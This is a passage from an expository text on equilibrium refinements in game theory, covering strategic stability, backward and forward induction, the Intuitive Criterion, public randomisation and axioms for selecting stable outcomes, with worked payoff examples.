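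| | II plays D | II plays *d* | II plays *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I plays D** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **I plays *d*** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **I plays *a*** | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

Working back from the end, each player prefers to stop at every opportunity, so Player I stops at once.

Player I stops at once in every Nash equilibrium. If II plays D with probability *q*, then *d* gives I a payoff of 3(1 − *q*), so stopping is optimal when *q* is at least 2/3. The equilibria form one component. The perfect equilibria are those in which II never plays *a*, since *d* weakly dominates it. In these equilibria, *q* ranges from 2/3 to 1, and II plays *d* with the remaining probability.

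The only KM-stable set consists of the two ends of this stretch. Suppose I sometimes passes by mistake. II then gets 2 from D, and from *d* she gets 4 times the probability that I passes again. If fewer than half of I's mistakes are *a*, II plays D for certain. If more than half are, II plays D with probability close to 2/3, which makes I indifferent between D and *d*. I then deliberately plays *d* just often enough to bring the share of *a* among his passes down to half. So for every small tremble, the game has an equilibrium near one end or the other.

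We now add a redundant strategy X that plays D, *d* and *a* with probabilities 1 − δ, δ/4 and 3δ/4, where δ is between 0 and 1. In the new tree, I first decides whether to take D. If not, I chooses between X and passing directly. II cannot tell whether I passed directly or through X.

In a sequential equilibrium, II stops if she reaches the last move, since 4 is more than 0, and I stops if he reaches his own second opportunity. The game that remains after I has turned D down is then:

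| | D | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1 − δ, 2δ | 1 − δ/4, 3δ |
| ***d*** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. II's best reply to X is *d*, I's best reply to that is *d*, II's best reply to that is D, and I's best reply to D is X. Both players must therefore mix. If II plays D with probability *q*, I is indifferent when

3(1 − *q*) = 1 − δ/4 − (3δ/4)*q*,

which gives

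*q* = (8 + δ)/(12 − 3δ).

If player I plays X with probability *b*, player II is indifferent when 2δ*b* + 2(1 − *b*) = 3δ*b*, so *b* = 2/(2 + δ). I's payoff from this part of the game is 4(1 − δ)/(4 − δ), which is less than 1, so I takes D at the start. This is the only sequential equilibrium of the new tree.

II's probability of playing D rises from 2/3 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 1, without reaching either value. At δ = 1/2, it is 17/21. All these trees have the same reduced normal form, so a solution must contain the equilibrium of each one. Because solutions are closed sets, it must also contain the two endpoints, and therefore the whole component of perfect equilibria. This component is also the Mertens-stable set of the game.

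### Beliefs in order of priority

The proof uses *lexicographic probability systems*, which Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel applied to equilibrium refinements in 1991. Such a system is an ordered list of beliefs. A player compares two strategies by their expected payoffs against the first belief, using each later belief only to break ties left by the earlier ones. In the four-move game, suppose II's first belief is that I stops at once. All of II's strategies then give her 0. If her second belief is that I plays *d* with probability 1/4 and *a* with probability 3/4, D gives 2 and *d* gives 3, so *d* is her best reply to the list.

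These lists describe trembles without using small numbers. Any sequence of trembling strategies has a subsequence that one can write as a first strategy, plus a vanishing share of a second, plus a share of a third that vanishes faster still, and so on. The list consists of these strategies in that order.

Govindan and Wilson use such lists to characterise robustness to trembles exactly in two-player games. Take a closed set of equilibria. It is robust if and only if, for every pair of mixed strategies τ that give every pure strategy positive probability, there is a list for each player with these properties:

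- The first beliefs in the two lists together form an equilibrium in the set.
- The last belief in each list gives positive weight to that player's τ, and may mix it with another strategy.
- Every pure strategy that appears in a list, other than as part of τ, is a best reply to the list for the other player.

In the four-move game, let player I's τ put 1/2 on D, 1/8 on *d* and 3/8 on *a*. Player I's list starts with D, and its second belief puts weight 1/5 on *d* and 4/5 on τ. This gives *d* and *a* a probability of 0.3 each, so player II is indifferent between D and *d*. Player II's list starts with the mixture that plays D with probability 2/3 and *d* with probability 1/3. If player II's τ puts 1/3 on each strategy, the second belief can be half τ and half D, which again gives D a probability of 2/3. Player I is therefore indifferent between D and *d* at both levels, which justifies the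 *d* in player I's list. The equilibrium in the set is the end of the component with *q* = 2/3.

We can get back to trembles from lists like these by combining the beliefs in each list, giving each belief much less weight than the one before. The resulting profile is close to the first belief, and the only part of it that may not be a best reply is τ, which has a tiny weight. Once we adjust the profile to give both players' τ the same weight, it is an equilibrium of the game with that tremble.

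### The proof for two players

Let *S* be a solution of a two-player game, and choose any τ for each player. The proof constructs the lists that the characterisation requires:

1. Build a tree in which each player first decides whether to play τ as a single choice and, if not, picks a pure strategy. Neither player observes what the other does. Since τ is a mixture of existing strategies, the tree has the same reduced normal form as the original game.
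2. By Invariance, this tree has a solution whose members all translate into members of *S*.
3. Choose action perturbations that give τ a probability of at least ε, and any pure strategy that is not a best reply a probability of at most ε².
4. By Strong Backward Induction, there are quasi-perfect profiles for these perturbations that converge to a member of the tree's solution as ε goes to zero. The limit translates into an equilibrium in *S*.
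5. Write these profiles as lists, and cut each list off after the first belief that includes τ. Pure strategies that are not best replies are far rarer than τ, so they do not appear before the cut. Everything left in the list, apart from τ itself, is a best reply.

These are the lists in the characterisation. Since τ uses all of a player's pure strategies, they must all be best replies if τ already appears in that player's first belief, and the condition then holds trivially. Since τ was arbitrary, *S* is robust to every small tremble.

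With more than two players, payoffs depend on products of the other players' probabilities. The proof therefore has to follow a curve of shrinking trembles that *S* is assumed not to withstand, and reproduce that curve with a chain of redundant strategies instead of a single one.

### Is "every perturbation" already the conclusion?

The definitions of Strong Backward Induction and robustness to trembles both begin with "for every small perturbation", so the assumption may seem to contain the result. Govindan and Wilson acknowledge the connection. Kohlberg and Mertens were led to stability by the ideal of an equilibrium that withstands every tremble, and Govindan and Wilson describe their assumption as a stronger version of that ideal.

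Strong Backward Induction can rule out some solutions without any redundant strategy. In the outside-option game with *x* = 0, for example, it rules out a solution that contains only equilibria with T, because an action perturbation can make player I slip to M and B equally often, and T does not survive such slips.

In the original tree of the four-move game, by contrast, the equilibrium in which both players stop at every opportunity satisfies Strong Backward Induction on its own. Passing at I's second opportunity is a mistake, so its probability goes to zero, and II can be nearly sure that I would stop there. No action perturbation of this tree makes *a* three times as common as *d*. A tremble in the table can, and the equilibrium does not survive it. Invariance lets an action perturbation have the same effect, because it turns a mixture with those proportions into a single choice.

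The theorem assumes, without justification, that a solution must withstand every pattern of errors, so someone who thinks one plausible pattern is enough can reject it. But the full assumption is not always necessary. For two-player games with perfect information and generic payoffs, Govindan and Wilson show that Invariance is enough if every solution contains a proper equilibrium.

The same is true of generic signalling games, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and another player sees only the message and responds. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps wrote in 1987 that they could offer no intuitive story for the full strength of stability in these games. Govindan and Wilson's proof adds only one redundant strategy, which almost always follows the sender's equilibrium strategy but occasionally sends a message that nobody sends in equilibrium. The probability of sending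 that message depends on the sender's information, and we can choose these probabilities so that a responder who attributes the message to this strategy forms any given belief. If a component fails the test for stability at some message and belief, adding the corresponding strategy produces a game in which no proper equilibrium belongs to that component.

Later axioms, beginning with those in Govindan and Wilson's *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games* (2012), require only that each solution contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, and they compensate with a broader form of invariance.

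### Why quasi-perfect equilibrium?

Sequential equilibrium is the more familiar form of backward induction, and it was enough for the four-move game. The general proof needs a stronger condition because its fifth step requires that a pure strategy be played rarely if it is worse than another against the trembles but equally good in the limit. Sequential equilibrium requires optimality only in the limit, so it would let a player use such a strategy freely.

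Govindan and Wilson also defend choosing quasi-perfect over sequential equilibrium on its merits, since a sequential equilibrium can use a dominated plan, as in van Damme's game. Kohlberg and Mertens had already argued that sequential equilibrium was not enough to imply stability, but they had not considered whether quasi-perfect equilibrium might be.

In their 2025 paper, Govindan and Wilson write that they would ideally state the backward induction axiom with sequential equilibrium, as the mildest extension of subgame perfection, but that their method of proof prevents this. Sequential and quasi-perfect equilibria coincide for generic payoffs, but the larger games in the proofs may have payoff ties. For two-player games, a referee of the 2006 paper showed that perfect equilibria of the normal form can replace quasi-perfect equilibria of the extensive form.

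Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2009), in *What is an Axiom for Backward Induction?*, raise the more basic objection that it is circular to define backward induction by requiring a solution to contain an equilibrium of some other kind. They quote Kohlberg and Mertens's own remark that properties such as sequentiality "cannot serve as a definition or an axiom". Their examples are papers that require a sequential or a proper equilibrium, but Strong Backward Induction has the same form.

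They instead propose a direct property, which involves solving a subgame on its own and deleting the moves that its solution never uses. Any outcome of a solution of the original tree should also be an outcome of some solution of the pruned tree, for at least one way of solving the subgame. Sequential equilibrium has this property, but proper equilibrium, which is stricter, does not. So requiring a solution to contain a sequential equilibrium may no longer express backward induction once other axioms narrow the choice.

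Their example has two players, Ann and Bob. If Ann goes Left, she gets 1, or 0 if Bob slips. If she goes Right, Bob can leave, which gives her 1/2 and is strictly worse for him than staying. If he stays, they play a simultaneous game in which Ann can guarantee herself an average of 1 by tossing a fair coin. Left is part of a proper equilibrium because Ann may think that Bob is more likely to leave by mistake than to slip after Left. Once we delete Bob's option to leave, the coin toss weakly dominates Left.

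This example does not count against Strong Backward Induction, which also covers errors of the opposite kind. If Bob's slip after Left is much more likely than his leaving after Right, Ann does better with Right, so no solution can consist only of equilibria in which she goes Left. The complaint about circularity remains. Govindan and Wilson suggest that one could restate the assumption in terms of lexicographic beliefs that make a worse strategy infinitely less likely than a better one. That version would refer to preferences and beliefs, and they think it could plausibly express quasi-perfection, but they did not prove this.

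### Committing to a mixture midway

Subgame perfection rejects the store's threat to fight because the store cannot commit to it. Yet in the expanded four-move game, Player I can reject D and then commit to X. Most passes in X are followed by another pass. Player I would never choose that second pass when the time came, since stopping there gives 3 and passing gives 0. Govindan and Wilson raise this problem and concede that it looks worse than the commitment that tables seem to assume in general.

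Their answer is that Invariance is combined with backward induction, which applies to every expanded tree. Player I may therefore choose X only where it is optimal, and player II's reply must be optimal given that X is available. In the four-move game, player I takes D at the start and so never uses X. X matters only as a possible explanation of a pass that player II does not expect.

This shows that the two assumptions are compatible, but not that the tree with X is the same game as the tree without it. For that, Govindan and Wilson rely on Kohlberg and Mertens's argument for invariance, which Govindan and Wilson find "entirely convincing". Someone who shares Selten's view of trees can reject that argument and keep the equilibrium in which both players always stop as the whole solution. In games with perfect information and generic payoffs, this disagreement does not affect the outcome,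 because the stable outcome is the one that backward induction selects. It affects only how much the solution specifies about moves that nobody expects to be made.

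## Forward induction: what an unexpected move reveals

Strong Backward Induction rejects T in the outside-option game because T does not survive every pattern of mistakes. Kohlberg and Mertens also gave a reason that does not involve mistakes. Player II moves only if Player I has turned down a guaranteed 2. B gives Player I at most 1, so a rational Player I must have chosen M in the hope of getting 3. Player II should therefore play L, and Player I, anticipating this, should choose M.

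Kohlberg and Mertens called this reasoning *forward induction*. In backward induction, players assume that the others will choose rationally in the future, whatever has happened so far, whereas in forward induction they assume that the others chose rationally in the past, as long as some rational plan could explain what happened. David Pearce had applied similar reasoning to game trees in 1984 without assuming that the players are in equilibrium.

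Hillas and Kohlberg point out that the argument for L does not depend on who moves first after Player I goes in. If Player II chose between L and R before Player I chose between M and B, and Player I did not see that choice, II would conclude that I *will* play M rather than that I *has* played M. If we accept invariance, the order of two unobserved moves does not matter, so there is no sharp distinction between rational past play and rational future play.

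### Why a subgame is not a game on its own

This reasoning led Kohlberg and Mertens to reject the requirement that a subgame have the same solutions inside a larger game as on its own. When *x* = 0 and Player I decides whether to go in before choosing between M and B, (B, R) is an equilibrium of the subgame after entry, and it would be self-enforcing if that subgame were the whole game. But if forward induction is right, (B, R) cannot follow I's decision to go in, because I would be giving up a payoff of 2 to get 1.

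The inference depends on the payoff that player I gave up. If T paid only 0.5, a rational player I could enter the subgame expecting either 3 or 1, and II would learn nothing. The prediction for the subgame thus depends on a payoff outside it. Man (2009) defends this dependence in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*. She argues that how play reaches a subgame carries information about what a player intends to do there, and she sees no decision-theoretic reason to make players ignore it.

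### Proposition 6B

In the outside-option game, T strictly dominates B, so Proposition 6A, on deleting dominated strategies, is enough to reject T. Forward induction also applies to strategies that are undominated in the whole game but are bad choices for a player who expects the proposed solution. Proposition 6B of the 1986 paper covers these strategies. A KM-stable set contains a KM-stable set of any game obtained by deleting a strategy that is not a best reply to any equilibrium in the set.

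The proof adds one step to that of Proposition 6A. Let *S* be the stable set and *d* the strategy. At every equilibrium in *S*, *d* is strictly worse than some other strategy. Since payoffs are continuous and *S* is closed, this remains true at all profiles close enough to *S*. So when the trembles are small, the equilibria near *S* use *d* only by mistake. The rest follows the earlier proof, giving *d* a tiny share of the mistakes and letting that share go to zero.

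Forward induction lets us delete a strategy only if it is not a best reply at any point of *S*, whereas Proposition 6A lets us delete strategies that are only weakly dominated. Hillas and Kohlberg trace both rules to the idea that players are never absolutely certain that the others will keep to the solution. A player with a slight doubt avoids a weakly dominated strategy, but the same doubt might make another strategy attractive if it ties for best somewhere in *S*.

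### A signalling game

In Kohlberg and Mertens's example for Proposition 6B, an incumbent is weak with probability 0.1 and strong with probability 0.9, and only the incumbent knows which. The incumbent signals "weak" or "strong", and an entrant sees the signal and decides whether to fight. The incumbent loses 1 for a false signal and 2 for being fought. The entrant gains 1 by fighting a weak incumbent, loses 1 by fighting a strong one, and gets 0 by not fighting.

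Let *w* be the probability that the entrant fights after the signal "weak", and *s* the probability that it fights after "strong". A weak incumbent gets −2*w* by telling the truth and −1 − 2*s* by bluffing, so bluffing is optimal when *w* − *s* ≥ 1/2. By the same calculation, a strong incumbent is willing to pose as weak when *s* − *w* ≥ 1/2. The two conditions cannot both hold, so at most one type of incumbent lies.

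*Everyone signals "strong".* The entrant learns nothing from the signal, and fighting has an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the entrant does not fight (*s* = 0). The weak incumbent is willing to bluff if *w* is at least 1/2. The equilibria with *w* from 1/2 to 1 form a component, and in all of them the weak incumbent gets −1 and the strong one gets 0.

If everyone signals "weak", then *w* = 0, and the strong incumbent is willing to lie when *s* is at least 1/2. This gives a second component, in which the weak incumbent gets 0 and the strong one gets −1.

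There are no other equilibria. If both types tell the truth, the entrant fights only after "weak", and the weak incumbent would rather bluff. If the weak incumbent bluffs only some of the time, the signal "weak" reveals his type, so *w* = 1, and he is indifferent only if *s* = 1/2. But the signal "strong" makes it even more likely that the incumbent is strong, so *s* = 0 and he would always bluff. If the strong incumbent lies only some of the time, the weak one never bluffs, so the signal "strong" proves that the incumbent is strong. Then *s* = 0, and the strong incumbent has no reason to lie.

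Sequential equilibrium allows both outcomes. When both types of incumbent signal "weak", the strong one gives up 1 unit of payoff to do so because the entrant would take the signal "strong" to mean that the incumbent is probably weak. The definition permits this belief, since one can assume that weak incumbents signal "strong" by mistake far more often than strong ones do.

In the component where everyone signals "weak", the weak incumbent gets 0, his highest possible payoff, while signalling "strong" would give him at most −1. So no plan in which the weak incumbent signals "strong" is a best reply to any equilibrium in this component. Proposition 6B lets us delete those plans, after which only a strong incumbent can signal "strong". Fighting after that signal is then weakly dominated, and Proposition 6A lets us delete that too. The strong incumbent now gets 0 by signalling "strong" and −1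 by signalling "weak", so he signals "strong", and no equilibrium in which everyone signals "weak" is left. The component therefore contains no KM-stable set.

Bluffing is not a dominated plan, because it gives the weak incumbent −1 instead of −2 against an entrant who fights only after "weak". It is a bad plan only for someone who expects the outcome under test, so deleting it requires Proposition 6B.

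The same reasoning supports the other component. When everyone signals "strong", the strong incumbent gets 0 and could get at most −1 by signalling "weak". So the entrant should attribute the signal "weak" to a weak incumbent and fight, and this threat makes the weak incumbent bluff.

### The Intuitive Criterion and its relatives

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this argument into a test for signalling games in general, the *Intuitive Criterion*, in 1987. Their best-known example has the same structure as the game above, with a choice between beer and quiche for breakfast as the signal. The test takes an equilibrium outcome and a message that nobody sends in it:

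1. Find the types of sender who would get less from the message than they get in equilibrium, even under the most favourable reply that the receiver could rationally make.
2. Assume that the receiver, on seeing the message, gives those types probability zero, unless this would exclude every type.
3. Reject the outcome if some remaining type would then gain from sending the message, whatever rational reply the receiver makes.

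If both types of incumbent signal "weak", step 1 excludes the weak incumbent. The entrant concludes that a "strong" signal comes from a strong incumbent and does not fight, so the strong incumbent gains 1 by sending it. Cho and Kreps compared the deviation to an implicit speech, in which the strong incumbent points out that a weak one could not benefit from this signal.

Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed stronger conditions in the same year, based on how readily different types would deviate, even when no type is certain to lose. Suppose a receiver can accept or reject the sender of an unexpected message. One type gains from sending it if the probability of acceptance is above 0.3, and another only if it is above 0.6. Both would gain from certain acceptance, so the Intuitive Criterion excludes neither. But every reply that would make the second type gain would also make the first gain.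 A condition called D1 therefore requires the receiver to give the second type probability zero.

The idea of a speech supports D1 less well than it supports the Intuitive Criterion. A sender of the second type who expects acceptance with probability 0.9 has a good reason to deviate, and D1 rules this type out only because it needs more optimism than the other type. D1 excludes more outcomes than the Intuitive Criterion, and stability excludes more still, but each step relies on finer comparisons of this kind.

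According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), economists use forward induction less often than backward induction, but it matters for signalling and for related models of bargaining and cheap talk.

### A stronger requirement from van Damme

Van Damme argued in 1989 that stability does not capture everything that forward induction suggests. Suppose one player can take an outside option or enter a two-player game, and only one equilibrium of that game gives the player more than the option does. Van Damme thought that, with generic payoffs, the only plausible outcome is that the player enters and both then play that equilibrium.

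He supported this with a game from the section on stable sets. Player I can play T and get 2, or go in and play U or D while player II chooses L, C or R. U gives player I 3, 0 and 3 against L, C and R, and D gives 0, 3 and 0. The subgame after going in has one pure equilibrium, (U, L), which gives player I 3, and two mixed equilibria, which each give player I 1.5. Under van Damme's requirement player I should go in, but player I plays T in some stable sets.

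Hillas and Kohlberg do not think that this intuition shows T to be unreasonable. Take the equilibrium in which player I plays T and player II plans L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. Player I then gets 2 from T, 2 from D and only 1 from U. If player II sees player I go in, it is hard to see why she should be sure that he played U, when D would have given him more. Player I may choose T because he is unsure whether player II will play L or C, and player II may be unsure which of the two he expected when he went in. Only one equilibrium of the subgame makes up for the 2 that player I gave up, but he could also have gone in without expecting an equilibrium of the subgame. Hillas and Kohlberg also note that van Damme called the excluded outcomes implausible but did not claim that they are not self-enforcing.

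### Govindan and Wilson's definition

Kohlberg and Mertens described forward induction only as a property of stable sets, so it remained unclear what the idea required of an outcome in a general game tree. Govindan and Wilson's *On Forward Induction* (2009) defines forward induction without mentioning stability.

Govindan and Wilson start from Philip Reny's concept of *weakly sequential equilibrium*. A strategy *excludes* an information set if following the strategy makes that set unreachable, whatever the others do. For example, a player who chooses T excludes his own later choice between M and B. A weakly sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and consistent beliefs, as in a sequential equilibrium, but each player's strategy must be optimal only at the information sets that it does not exclude.

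Man explains why forward induction needs this weaker starting point. In Reny's interpretation, part of a player's strategy is the player's own rational plan. The rest covers the information sets that the plan excludes, and it describes what the other players predict this player would do after abandoning the plan. Forward induction restricts these predictions, but sequential equilibrium has already restricted them by solving each subgame as if nothing had happened before it.

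The definition has three parts:

- A pure strategy is *relevant* for an outcome if there is a weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome in which the strategy is optimal at every information set that it does not exclude.
- An information set is relevant for the outcome if a profile of relevant strategies reaches it.
- The outcome *satisfies forward induction* if at least one weakly sequential equilibrium leads to it and has players believe, at every relevant information set, that the others are using only relevant strategies.

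In the outside-option game with *x* = 0, the outcome in which Player I chooses T does not satisfy forward induction. In the equilibria with this outcome, Player II plays L with some probability *q* between 0 and 2/3. M is relevant because it gives Player I 2, as much as T, when *q* is 2/3. B is irrelevant because it never gives more than 1. Forward induction therefore requires Player II to believe that Player I chose M if Player II's information set is reached. Player II then plays L, which makes M better than T for Player I.

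Relevance has to be defined using all the equilibria with the same outcome. If we considered only (T, R), M would give I 0 and would not be relevant. No relevant strategy would then reach II's information set, so II could believe anything there. Man interprets the definition as describing a deviating player who knows the outcome but is unsure which of the equilibria that produce it the others have in mind. The definition therefore assumes that a player who departs from the expected outcome had originally expected it too.

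### Forward induction from invariance

Hillas and Kohlberg had noticed that one can often derive forward induction instead of assuming it. When *x* = 0, adding the lottery Z between T and M produces a tree whose only subgame perfect equilibrium is (M, L). The same method worked in every example they examined, including those that Cho and Kreps had used to argue that stability was too strong. In a game of Mertens's with payoff ties, adding two lotteries produced a tree whose only subgame perfect outcome differs from that of the original tree, so a solution would have to contain equilibria with both outcomes.

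In an early version of *On Forward Induction*, Wilson and Govindan (2007) stated Hillas and Kohlberg's conjecture that if a backward induction outcome is immune to adding redundant strategies, it should survive the deletion of strategies that are inferior replies to all equilibria with that outcome. They proved it for two-player game trees with perfect recall, using quasi-perfect equilibrium as the form of backward induction. They also proved a version for sets of equilibria that contain a proper equilibrium of every game with the same reduced normal form.

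The published theorem uses only sequential equilibrium. In two-player games with generic payoffs, an outcome satisfies forward induction if every game with the same reduced normal form has a sequential equilibrium with an equivalent outcome. So anyone who accepts invariance and backward induction has to accept forward induction in these games, whether or not they find its account of players' past intentions convincing.

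To see why this should be true, we can generalise the role that Z plays in the outside-option game. Suppose Player I settles on a complete plan in secret before play starts, and Player II then moves as in the original tree. Player I chooses in three stages:

1. He either adopts a plan that he uses in the equilibrium or goes on to the next stage.
2. He either adopts one of the other relevant plans or goes on.
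3. He chooses among the irrelevant plans and a lottery. The lottery follows his equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ it picks one of the relevant plans at random.

The lottery is redundant, so the tree still has the same reduced normal form. By assumption, it has a sequential equilibrium with the outcome in question. If an irrelevant plan is strictly worse for Player I than his equilibrium strategy at every equilibrium with this outcome, it is also worse than the lottery when δ is small enough, because the lottery is then worth almost as much as the equilibrium strategy. A sequentially rational Player I who reached stage 3 would therefore choose the lottery.

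In the trembles that determine Player II's beliefs, the irrelevant plan is infinitely rarer than the lottery. The lottery picks each relevant plan with a fixed probability, so the irrelevant plan is also infinitely rarer than every relevant plan. At any information set that a relevant plan reaches, II therefore gives the irrelevant plan probability zero, as forward induction requires.

A complete proof has to treat both players' beliefs at once. It also has to handle plans that are as good as the equilibrium strategy on the expected path and are suboptimal only after an unexpected move by the other player.

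With three or more players, the last step of this argument can fail because a player's beliefs are then about combinations of the other players' plans. Suppose Player II uses an irrelevant plan far more rarely than any relevant one. A combination that includes this plan may still be more likely than a combination of relevant plans if Player III's plan in the first is much more common than Player III's plan in the second. In 2007, Wilson and Govindan needed slightly stronger versions of invariance and properness for such games.

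### Criticisms of the definition

The definition applies to trees, and Zheng (2017), in *Strong Forward Induction*, reports that Man found it not to be invariant: it can give different answers for trees with the same reduced normal form. Zheng adds that it does not guarantee admissibility either. A small game shows the difficulty with admissibility. After M or B, Player II chooses among three replies without knowing which move I made:

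| | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |

M weakly dominates B, but the two strategies give player I the same payoffs when player II plays L or R, and II never chooses C deliberately. When II plays L with probability 2/3, T, M and B all give player I a payoff of 2, so B is as relevant as M. Under forward induction, II can then attribute an unexpected move to B and play R, so T survives. II's belief that player I used a weakly dominated strategy supports this outcome.

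Man's remedy uses the normal form and follows a version of the definition that Govindan and Wilson outlined in an appendix. A strategy is relevant only if it is a best reply to a sequence of small trembles that lead to an equilibrium with the outcome in question. Relevant strategies must be infinitely more likely than irrelevant ones. In the game above, trembles give C some probability, so B is always worse than M and is irrelevant. Player II must then believe that Player I chose M, and T fails.

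The revised definition depends only on the reduced normal form and satisfies admissibility. Man proves that every KM-stable set with a single outcome contains an equilibrium that satisfies the definition, so these equilibria exist in all trees with generic payoffs. They need not satisfy backward induction, but in trees with generic payoffs at least one of their outcomes is also a sequential equilibrium outcome in every equivalent tree.

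Man also shows that forward induction differs from deleting inferior strategies one after another. An irrelevant strategy keeps a tiny probability in the trembles and can still break ties, whereas a deleted one plays no part in them. The order of deletion can also matter, while forward induction makes all irrelevant strategies unlikely at the same time. One can repeat the procedure by asking which strategies are relevant for the surviving equilibria, but Man is cautious about this because each round assumes that the players share a more detailed understanding of the equilibrium.

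Zheng objects that even this version does not rank the irrelevant strategies, so a player may regard a dominated strategy as more likely than the one that dominates it when both are irrelevant. Zheng's *strong forward induction* also requires undominated strategies to be infinitely more likely than dominated ones, and the test is repeated. Zheng proves that every KM-stable set inside a single component contains an equilibrium that passes this test.

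These criticisms concern the wording of the definition and don't count against stability. Both proofs rely on the fact that a KM-stable set has an equilibrium near it for every pattern of trembles, including patterns in which some strategies are far rarer than others.

### Public randomisation

A more radical objection is that forward induction depends on leaving something out of the game. *Forward Induction and Public Randomization* (Gul and Pearce, 1996) uses another game with an outside option. Player I can take 7 or enter. After entry, the players move simultaneously, and Player I gets 10 if they coordinate on one pair of moves, 1 if they coordinate on the other, and 0 if they fail to match. Player II also wants to match. By forward induction, Player II should infer that a Player I who gave up 7 must be aiming for the 10, so Player I should enter.

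Now suppose that after I's first decision, but before the simultaneous moves, both players see the result of a public lottery. With probability 2/3 it leads them to coordinate on the pair that gives I 10, and with probability 1/3 on the other pair. Going in is now worth

(2/3) · 10 + (1/3) · 1 = 7,

the same as staying out. If I goes in, II can conclude that I was indifferent. Nothing about the move implies that I will refuse to play for the 1 when the lottery calls for it, so the threat that the lottery might do so keeps I from gaining by going in.

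Gul and Pearce study *stage games*, in which players move simultaneously within each period and know what happened in earlier periods. They call an action *threatening* if deviating to it would lower a player's payoff under the proposed equilibrium but raise it if the players then switched to some other subgame perfect equilibrium. They prove that if each period starts with a public lottery, every subgame perfect outcome is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium without threatening actions.

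The second result answers, for generic payoffs, the objection that such equilibria depend on convenient beliefs about moves that nobody makes. In it, Player I deliberately goes in with a small probability ε, so II's information set is on the expected path and II has no unexpected move to interpret. The resulting equilibrium can be as close as we like to the one in which I stays out.

Gul and Pearce deliberately made their test strict, so that their results would not depend on a mild version of forward induction. In another of their examples, Player III can throw away 1 before Players I and II play a game in which III has no move. Players I and II can coordinate on an equilibrium that gives them 5 each and III nothing, or on one that gives them 1 each and III 5. The test rejects the natural equilibrium, in which III keeps the money and the others get 5 each, because III would gain by throwing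 the money away if that somehow persuaded the others to switch. Gul and Pearce consider this a weak reason for rejecting it, since III has no later move to signal. They also do not consider the signalling of private information, so their results do not affect the Intuitive Criterion.

Govindan and Robson (1998), in *Forward induction, public randomization, and admissibility*, replied that the equilibrium in the main example uses an inadmissible strategy. If player I goes in and then follows the lottery, he gets at most 10 when it calls for the first pair and at most 1 when it calls for the second, so his expected payoff is at most 7. He gets the full 7 only if player II also follows the lottery with probability 1. Taking the 7 at the start therefore weakly dominates this strategy. A player with any doubt about II would never go in with this plan, so II has no good reason to think that player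 I is following it. The equilibrium in which player I goes in deliberately with probability ε uses the same plan, so it is also inadmissible.

Govindan and Robson also show that choosing other equilibria does not restore Gul and Pearce's results if admissibility is required. Someone who accepts sequential equilibrium but not admissibility can still hold that public lotteries remove the force of forward induction in stage games.

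## Axioms that select stable outcomes

Strong Backward Induction assumes that a solution withstands every pattern of small mistakes, which is close to the stability result it is used to derive. Govindan and Wilson later replaced it with a weaker axiom, which requires each solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium. To derive stability from this weaker axiom, they extended invariance to cover irrelevant players as well as irrelevant strategies.

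### A bystander who rescues a threat

In an appendix to their 1986 paper, Kohlberg and Mertens showed that invariance to redundant strategies is not enough, because dummy players, who have no influence on anyone else, can make a bad equilibrium sequential in every equivalent tree. This happens in a variant of the entry game.

Suppose the entrant and the store choose simultaneously. Invariance rules out the store's plan to fight, because the same table also describes the tree in which the store moves only after seeing the entrant come in. Now add a security firm that earns 1 if the store plans to fight and 0 otherwise. The firm never makes a move. With its payoff listed last, the table is:

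| | Fight | Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 0 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 0 |

In every tree for this table, the store must choose even when the entrant stays out, because the firm's payoff still depends on the store's plan. The store can't know whether the entrant has come in, because it could then fight in one case and acquiesce in the other, which no mixture of its two plans can do. If the store is certain that the entrant stays out, both plans give it 3, so fighting is optimal. (Out, Fight) is therefore a sequential equilibrium in every tree with this reduced normal form.

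Quasi-perfect equilibrium would still reject the threat, since Fight is weakly dominated. But the firm has no influence on the entrant or the store, so its presence should not affect what they do. Mertens's *small worlds* property captures this by requiring that, if a group of players' payoffs depend only on choices made within the group, the solutions of the game they play among themselves are exactly the solutions of the larger game, restricted to the group's strategies. The entrant and the store form such a group, so we can drop the firm and then apply invariance to reject Fight.

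### Embedding one game in another

Govindan and Wilson combined small worlds with invariance. Call the original players *insiders* and the additional ones *outsiders*. A larger game *embeds* the original game if we can translate what the insiders do in it into mixed strategies of the original game, so that:

- An insider's translated strategy depends only on that insider's choice and the outsiders' choices, and varies linearly with each player's probabilities.
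- Whatever the outsiders do, each insider can still produce every mixed strategy of the original game.
- The insiders' payoffs are those of the original game at the translated strategies.

The second condition holds exactly when, for every original pure strategy, each insider has a copy that the outsiders cannot affect. An insider's other strategies are redundant, but an outsider may decide which mixture of the original strategies each one represents. In the outside-option game, for example, an outsider could decide whether the lottery Z leads to T with probability 1/4 or 3/4. Player I could have run either lottery anyway, and T, M and B are still available.

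In the 2006 proof, we choose the weights in the redundant strategies before solving the game. An outsider can instead choose them in response to what the players plan. In Gul's game from the section on stable sets, Player III can stop and get 2, or go on and choose a letter that Players I and II want to match. In the bad equilibria, III stops, and I and II both plan *a* or both plan *b*. We add a strategy Z for III that stops with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes on with a letter picked by an outsider. The outsider gets 1 if this letter differs from the one Player I plans, and 0 otherwise. Players I and II and the outsider commit to their plans in advance. III first decides whether to stop and, if not, whether to use Z or go on directly.

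Suppose I and II plan *a*. The outsider then picks *b*. Going on directly gives III at most 1, while Z gives 1.9, so when III goes on by mistake, it is almost always by choosing Z. The letter is then almost always *b*, and I does better to switch to *b*, which gives 1 instead of 0. The same argument rules out the equilibrium in which I and II both plan *b*. Backward induction in the original tree already rejects both equilibria, so here the outsider only illustrates the method, which replaces the rule that sent III's mistakes to *b* when the others planned *a* with a player's best reply.

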